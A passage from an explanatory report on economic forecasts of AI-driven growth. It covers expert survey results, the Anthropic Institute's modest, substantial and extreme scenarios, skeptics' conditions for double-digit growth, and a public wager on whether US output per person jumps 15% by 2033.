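Economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed to the long delays with electricity, cars and personal computers. One economist expected AI to spread faster than those technologies but doubted that companies outside the most AI-intensive industries would gain much by 2030. Others mentioned an aging population, lower immigration and trade wars.

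According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of its survey, some economists also expected growth to be limited by shortages of energy and chips and by the time needed to build power plants, data centers and robot factories. Many respondents expected much of the productivity gain to come from this construction, and that part of the gain would count as growth in capital rather than TFP. This fits the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 in the rapid scenario, where labor productivity grows 3.2% a year and TFP only 2.0%.

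The survey's questions about growth and productivity set conditions only on AI progress and six government policies, so respondents did not forecast what would happen if energy became abundant or computing suddenly became much cheaper. The closest condition was a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the government would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure and speed up permits for chip factories, data centers and the power supplies they need. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists expected this policy to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. That figure is a poor guide to the effect of a technical breakthrough because the policy also included a new sales tax to pay for it.

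Respondents could still build a breakthrough into their own forecasts, and one superforecaster did. This person expected quantum computers to multiply available computing power from 2030 and fusion to make electricity abundant by 2050. Their forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s were 5.3% in the slow scenario, 8.0% in the moderate one and 10.4% in the rapid one. The 5.3% was the average US growth rate from 1949 to 1969, and the other two were multiples of it. Since all three forecasts include the same breakthroughs, they don't show how much growth the forecaster thought fusion or quantum computing would add.

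Economists did not seem to expect AI to use a very large share of US electricity. Their median forecast for AI's share in 2050 was 8%, or 15% in the rapid scenario, while AI experts and superforecasters both forecast 19.5% in that scenario. An energy breakthrough could greatly increase total supply without changing these shares, so the forecasts don't rule one out.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

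Two economists can disagree about future growth because they expect different amounts of AI progress, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Karger and colleagues tried to separate these two sources of disagreement by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios and compared them with the rapid one. The last column below converts the shares for 2025–29 into standard deviations, in percentage points of annual growth.

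| Source of the spread in economists' GDP forecasts | Share of variance, 2025–29 | Share of variance, 2045–49 | Standard deviation, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 1.3 |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 0.6 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 0.3 |
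| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1 |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. They disagree almost entirely about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. AI experts show the same pattern. For 2045–49, disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounts for 31% of the variance in their forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.4%.

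Tom Cunningham of METR reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, much less over how quickly firms would adopt it or how easily it could replace human services. Published forecasts give his view some support. Acemoglu assumed AI not much more capable than GPT-4 in his low estimate, while models of explosive growth assume AI that can automate both production and research.

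The two conclusions are easier to reconcile once we see why the last share in the table is so small. If two economists agree on growth within each scenario, then

**difference in their growth forecasts = difference in probability of rapid AI × extra growth from rapid AI**

The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between about 7% and 20%. If two economists at opposite ends of that range both think rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth, their forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If they both think it would add 20 points, their forecasts differ by 2.6 points. Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress therefore matters little among people who expect it to have a modest effect, but could matter a great deal among people who expect an enormous one. The researchers capped growth forecasts at 10% when they calculated the variance, which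 reduced the influence of respondents with the most extreme views.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are broad. Two economists might both picture "rapid" AI but imagine quite different systems, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy. It does the same with disagreement over whether AI progress will be slow or moderate, though by a rough estimate this accounts for only 1 or 2% of the variance. Disagreement about electricity and chips is harder to separate. An economist who expects a power shortage and one who expects fusion could agree completely about what AI will be able to do and still forecast very different growth.

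A second survey partly supports the researchers' conclusion. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shortened version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer surveys every month. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the original survey. Yet the median unconditional growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5% in both surveys. For 2045–49, it was 3.0% on the panel and 2.5% in the original survey. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison doesn't show how any one economist would respond to faster AI progress.

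### How the survey handles a sudden change

The rapid scenario is itself a sudden change, since AI would have to go from assisting people to surpassing them at most tasks in about five years. But the first growth forecast may cover very little of what follows, because it only runs to the start of 2030. Respondents were judging what AI could do by the end of that year, so AI could reach the scenario's level after the forecast period ends.

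A five-year average also doesn't show when growth speeds up. An average of 3.3% could mean growth of 3.3% every year, or four years at 2.4% followed by one at 7%. The forecast would look the same in both cases, although in the second the economy would be changing dramatically by the end of the period.

The survey has no growth forecasts for the years between the start of 2030 and the start of 2045. The productivity booms from factory electrification and from computers each lasted about a decade, so a boom of that length could begin and end within the gap. Suppose growth rose from 2.5% to 6% in 2032 and fell back to 2.5% ten years later. The economy would end up 40% larger than without the boom, yet someone who foresaw this would give the same forecasts for the periods before and after the gap as someone who expected 2.5% throughout. Karger and colleagues estimate that GDP in 2050 would be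 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the unconditional forecast, but they assumed that growth changes smoothly across the missing years.

A breakthrough 5 to 20 years after December 2026 would come between late 2031 and late 2046. The survey has no growth forecast for the first 13 of those 15 years.

The forecasts for the late 2040s are also limited because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every scenario, though later in some. Another thought most of the gains would already have arrived by then, leaving little difference in growth between the scenarios. Either view would narrow the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts, even if AI had already transformed the economy.

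### What the medians leave out

A median does not change if the highest forecasts become more extreme. If five people forecast growth of 2%, 3%, 3.5%, 5% and 6%, the median is 3.5%. It is still 3.5% if the last two raise their forecasts to 15% and 30%.

Some respondents gave extreme forecasts. A quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. One economist gave a 90th-percentile forecast of 20% for that period and a 10th-percentile forecast of −100%, citing at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. A superforecaster also entered −100%, seeing a 40% chance of human extinction if AI matched all human abilities. These answers hardly affect the economists' median range of 1.0% to 7.0%.

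Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have kept their forecasts too close to past growth because the survey showed historical data next to each question. Past growth is usually a sensible starting point for forecasting GDP, but it is a much weaker guide when the question assumes that machines can do most human work.

### How the forecasts compare with results so far

Nobody can score the main forecasts until 2030, but there is some early evidence. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In February 2026, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person twelve hours. METR's tasks are easier to check than most freelance work, and the scenario also required AI to be as reliable and cheap as people. Still, AI seems to be well ahead of the slow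 scenario in programming, and economists may have given that scenario too high a probability. The panel's economists gave it a median of 25%, compared with 40% in the original survey before weighting.

Economists' forecast for AI's electricity use may also be low. They expected AI's share of US electricity use to rise from about 1% in 2024 to 4% in 2030, or to 7.4% in the rapid scenario. The rise to 4% is growth of 26% a year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers worldwide grew about twice that fast in 2025, according to the IEA. The survey question included an Epoch AI estimate that AI could use around 10% of US electricity by 2030.

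Adoption looks closer to what economists expected. They forecast that workers would use generative AI in 10.1% of their working hours by the start of 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in late 2024. Realtid's figure of just under 6% is more than a third of the way from the 2024 estimate to the forecast, after about two of the five years, though the two estimates may not be fully comparable.

Productivity growth does not yet show which scenario is occurring. Economists forecast average growth of 2.0% a year for 2025–29 in the slow scenario, 2.5% in the moderate one and 3.2% in the rapid one. Output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is closest to the slow forecast, but economists would also expect a year of slow growth if AI had advanced quickly and firms had only begun to adopt it.

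## Double-digit growth: Anthropic's scenarios and the wager against a growth explosion

Economists in the survey expected US growth of only 3.3% a year even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. Some people who work on AI expect far more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas tells people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. After 15 years, an economy would be about 4 times as large at 10% a year, 51 times at 30%, and nearly 33,000 times if it doubled every year.

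The economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote these predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and argue against them, but they accept that a standard textbook model can produce such growth.

### Growth when machines do all the work

Output normally requires both machines and workers. If machines earn 40% of income and workers 60%, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by about 32% (2^0.4). The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 32%, so investment alone cannot keep growth going.

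Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what growth theory implies if AI can do essentially all work. In the simplest case, doubling the machines doubles output, because nothing else is scarce. The economy then grows as fast as it can build machines:

**growth rate = share of output invested / machines needed per unit of yearly output − rate of wear**

Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output, needs $3.50 worth of machines for each dollar of yearly output, and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year. It would grow by 0.25 / 3.5 − 0.05, or about 2% a year, no faster than the United States does now. If it needed only $1 worth of machines, it would grow 20% a year. Full automation removes the limit set by the number of workers, but growth is explosive only if machines are also cheap for what they produce.

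A breakthrough matters much more in such an economy. If cheaper energy and computing halved the cost of the machines, from $3.50 to $1.75 per dollar of output, growth would rise from 2% to 9% and stay there. In today's economy, the same breakthrough would mainly raise the level of output once. Fast growth also requires machines that last. If most were chips that lost 30% of their value a year, the economy in the 20% example would shrink.

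### When some tasks stay human

Bottleneck tasks limit the whole economy as they limit AI research, and the limit again depends on σ, which measures how easily cheap tasks can make up for scarce ones. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set σ at 0.5 and count 62% of American jobs as cognitive (management, professional, sales and office work).

The table shows the highest possible gain, and the average growth rate if the economy took 15 years to reach it. It treats all work as done by humans at the start and leaves out other sources of growth.

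| Share of tasks machines take over | Largest gain if σ = 0 | Growth over 15 years | Largest gain if σ = 0.5 | Growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.4% | 2 times | 4.9% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 4 times | 9.7% |
| 62% (all cognitive work) | 2.7 times | 6.7% | 7 times | 13.9% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% | 100 times | 35.9% |

Bottleneck tasks limit how large the economy can get, but it could still grow very fast for years before reaching that limit. For growth to average more than 10% a year for 15 years, even in the more favorable case, machines would have to take over more than half of all work and do it at almost no cost. Displaced workers would also have to move to the remaining tasks.

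### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and Jones wrote their September 2026 paper with three co-authors for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. They say the views are their own. Their model starts from the task formula that Acemoglu used, then adds capital investment, unemployment and the discovery of new ideas. It runs to the start of 2030.

For the starting point in mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimated which tasks AI affects by looking at how people use Anthropic's Claude at work. They estimated how often AI actually does those tasks mainly from Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

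| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI does those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26 to 36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of it that AI does without a worker | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
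| New human tasks per 100 automated | | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, the modeled economy would grow 2% a year. The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The extreme scenario shows what would have to happen for growth to exceed 15%, but is not evidence that growth will do so.

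### How growth reaches 15%

Korinek and colleagues model the spread of AI with S-shaped curves, and with their inputs, most of the change comes late. In the extreme scenario, AI does about 3% of all work at the start of 2027, 7% a year later, 17% at the start of 2029 and 30% at the start of 2030, so almost half of the increase comes in the last year.

The task formula (labor's share of costs × share of work done with AI × saving) gives the following gains in TFP:

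**start of 2029: 0.60 × 0.17 × 0.70 = 7.1%**

**start of 2030: 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 14.4%**

The savings are measured in logarithms, so 0.80 means a 55% fall in cost. AI's contribution to TFP doubles in a single year. The exact calculation, which includes ordinary progress, gives TFP growth of 7.3% for that year. Most of the other half of GDP growth comes from investment. By 2030 the economy has 56% more capital than it would have without AI.

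Faster invention adds very little. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, partly because new ideas take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues set AI's abilities in advance, so research in the model doesn't improve them. They also left out robots, which is the main reason they stopped at 2030.

The assumption about adoption looks hardest to meet. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work by the start of 2030, about three times the share of working hours in which surveyed economists expected workers to use it. But Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the starting figure of 1.4% may be too low. Realtid's figure for the share of working hours spent using AI is about four times as high, though an hour spent using AI may not equal an hour of work done by AI.

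Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, and a quarter of the results were about 10% or higher. Only 3,259 people answered every question, and few of them could know much about what they were asked to estimate, such as how often firms would use AI.

### If chips and power are slow to arrive

Korinek and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the supply of capital. In their main version, the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. They chose a fairly high number because companies can build data centers in a year or two and raise money for them around the world. This reasoning doesn't apply to a data center that waits five years for a grid connection.

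| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main version) | +8.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| No limit | +10.0% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

A breakthrough that made power or chips easy to get would have roughly the same effect as moving down this table. It would add at most 3.6 percentage points to GDP in the substantial scenario but as much as 22 in the extreme one. Abundant energy would therefore raise GDP much more if AI could already do a large share of the work. Wages are even more sensitive to the supply of capital, because when capital is scarce, its owners keep most of the gains. The estimate is rough, since the model treats chips, power plants and office buildings as one kind of capital.

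### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5% a year to be a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10% to be extremely unlikely. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. They also expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, so they disagree with the AI companies mainly about how those abilities would affect the economy.

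They suggest asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming ten times as rich would require growth of 16.6% a year, compared with 4.7% for becoming twice as rich. If the economy grew only 2% a year for the first five years, it would then have to grow 6% a year to double by year fifteen, or 25% a year to grow tenfold. This calculation is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it doesn't show that tenfold growth is impossible.

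Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once. The second column gives an assessment of how a breakthrough in energy or computing would affect each.

| Condition | Effect of a breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Firms automate work quickly throughout the economy | AI pays for more tasks, but firms still have to reorganize, and physical work needs robots |
| People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce | Energy stops being scarce, but land and personal attention do not |
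| Customers buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it | Investment costs less, but customers may have no more to spend |
| AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much value | No help, and attackers get cheaper computing too |
| AI automates research, and technology improves explosively | Laboratories can run more experiments, but progress keeps accelerating only if each gain makes the next one easier enough |

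The breakthrough itself can make the second condition fail. Suppose people spend $50 on goods that machines make and $50 on things that need human work. If the price of the machine-made goods then falls 99% and people buy ten times as many, they spend only $5 on them, or 9% of their total spending. GDP statistics weight each product by what people spend on it, so even if machine-made output then grew 50% a year, it would add only about 4.5 points to GDP growth. If people instead bought a hundred times as much, their spending would stay at $50 and the same growth would add 25 points. People have found many new uses for computing as it got cheaper, but they may not want a hundred times as much of everything machines can make.

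The third condition is a problem for the extreme scenario. In that scenario, workers as a group earn about as much in 2030 as they would have without AI, while the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that unemployed people spend less and firms then cut investment.

Moll and Imas seem to go too far in requiring all five conditions. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth passes 15% with hardly any help from faster invention, because automation and investment are enough for a few years. Faster invention, the fifth condition, matters more for sustained growth, since the gain from automating existing work eventually runs out.

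Moll and Imas suggest that people in AI may extrapolate from their own surroundings, have a motive to believe in fast growth, or find the mathematics too attractive. Some of these explanations are plausible, but they have no bearing on whether the predictions are right.

### A slow acceleration in the historical record

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), another paper Jones worked on, points the other way. Jones and Tonetti measured how automation raised US productivity in the past and used the results to simulate the future. Simulated output is 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be with constant growth. The acceleration raises average annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points over the first twenty years and 0.7 over the next twenty. In every path they considered, growth eventually rises to at least 5% a year.

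In Jones and Tonetti's account, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than workers. Suppose people get 1% better at a task each year and machines get 6% better. Twenty years after the switch, the machine does 2.6 times as much work as a person would for the same money. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have had essentially no TFP growth up to 2023.

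In one simulation, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in a finite time. In another, a few tasks stay human forever and growth eventually slows. Output per person is very similar in both for the next 75 years, because the last few tasks hardly matter until machines have taken over nearly all the others.

A breakthrough could change this pattern. If a new chip made AI ten times cheaper overnight, machines would take over many tasks for far less than workers cost, and firms would save money immediately. Korinek and colleagues assume such savings, of 26 to 55%, which is one reason their model can produce faster growth. Jones and Tonetti project a slow acceleration from a past in which such savings were rare, so their projection is weaker evidence about a sudden change than about a continuation of the trend.

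Jones and Tonetti warn in their January 2026 draft that their numbers are likely to change, mainly because they used ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks firms had automated at different times.

### The case for an explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to replace human labor broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times as fast. First, an economy that can add workers as easily as machines has increasing returns, because doubling both doubles output and the extra workers also come up with new ideas. Second, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly. If AI did as much work as 1% of the human workforce and grew 2.5x a year, in line with recent sales of computing power, it would match the entire workforce in five years. Third, automating many tasks within a short period would bring gains that used to take generations. They consider nine objections, including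 regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

The results of *GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation, surprised the people who built it. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated about 50 to 70%. Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which AI does 30% of work, has growth not far below 20%. AI would have to keep taking over new tasks to sustain that pace. With *GATE*'s value for σ, automating 30% of tasks can raise output to at most about 2.5 times its starting level, which an economy growing 20% a year would reach in five years.

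Korinek and colleagues say their model probably understates the effect of innovation because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. They contrast it with a 2026 paper by Korinek, Davidson, Halperin and Houlden, in which automated research makes growth accelerate explosively. There, better AI speeds up invention, inventions allow more automation, and the larger economy pays for still more research.

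Besiroglu also appeals to history in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk. Growth sped up after people began farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so he thinks another acceleration would fit the long-run record. He adds that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. The comparison is weaker for the United States, because those countries could copy existing technology and import machines. The other participant warns that a model's simplifications become less safe the further one takes the model from the conditions it was built to explain.

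### Robots, and the energy they would need

A lasting growth explosion would almost certainly need robots. If AI did all cognitive work but no physical work, output could grow at most about sevenfold, even with σ at 0.5. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive jobs rise to 34% above what they would be without AI, so firms would have a strong reason to replace those workers too.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* takes this further (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work). Robots that can build factories, power plants and more robots would bring the economy close to the one in the growth equation, where machines are the only scarce input. If a set of machines could reproduce itself in a year, output could double every year, as Douglas suggests. If it took five years, output would grow about 15%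 a year.

Energy would matter far more in such an economy than it does for AI alone. Suppose output grew 20% a year for 15 years and electricity use grew in proportion. The world would then need 15 times as much electricity, but at the IEA's forecast growth rate of 3.6% a year it would have only 1.7 times as much. Robots could build solar panels, but they would need metals, land and time. A large energy breakthrough might therefore be necessary to sustain an economic explosion, even if it did little to start one.

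### The wager

In August 2026, Moll and another skeptic bet against three people who think explosive growth could come soon. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Expects fast growth | Stake | Expects no fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

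The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. This rule excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 106 in a year, it would have grown almost 18% but would be only 6% above its previous peak. Only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

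The two sides will use figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates US GDP. The bet ends as soon as one quarter qualifies, or when the agency publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, expected in early 2034. If a result falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the agency's third estimate. They will adjust the payments for inflation, and nobody has put money into escrow. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay his $40,000 to a charity.

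At four to one, the bet breaks even for both sides if the chance of fast growth is 20%. The fast-growth side presumably thinks the chance is higher, and the other side thinks it is lower. But the odds are only a rough guide to what either side believes, because money may be worth less to someone in a much richer world. If a winner valued each dollar half as much in that world, the break-even chance would be one in three.

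Marginal Revolution's blog post *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) called the dispute genuine and sided with Moll. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000 and named the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side. The August document doesn't mention Patel. He may have joined later on the same terms as MacAskill, which would double Moll's stake to $80,000.

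Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, the fast-growth side would win the bet in 2030. The scenario's 15.4% growth is a logarithmic rate, equal to an ordinary rate of 16.6%, or about 16% per person if the population grows as slowly as the model's labor force. Growth in the substantial scenario would fall far short. Construction alone could hardly be enough either, because 15% growth in a $30 trillion economy is $4.5 trillion, more than six times the $700 billion of AI investment in the earlier example.

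An energy breakthrough probably couldn't arrive in time to affect the result, since even optimistic schedules have the first commercial fusion plants opening around the early 2030s. A breakthrough would matter more for an older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. That bet runs until 2043 and is decided by whether, in any year, either world output or world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Explosive physical growth driven by robots would probably show up in energy use even if statisticians had trouble measuring output.

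A win for Moll in 2034 would not show that his baseline of 4 to 5% was right. He would still win if output per person grew 10% a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2033, which would make Americans almost twice as rich and put growth within the range Amodei gave.
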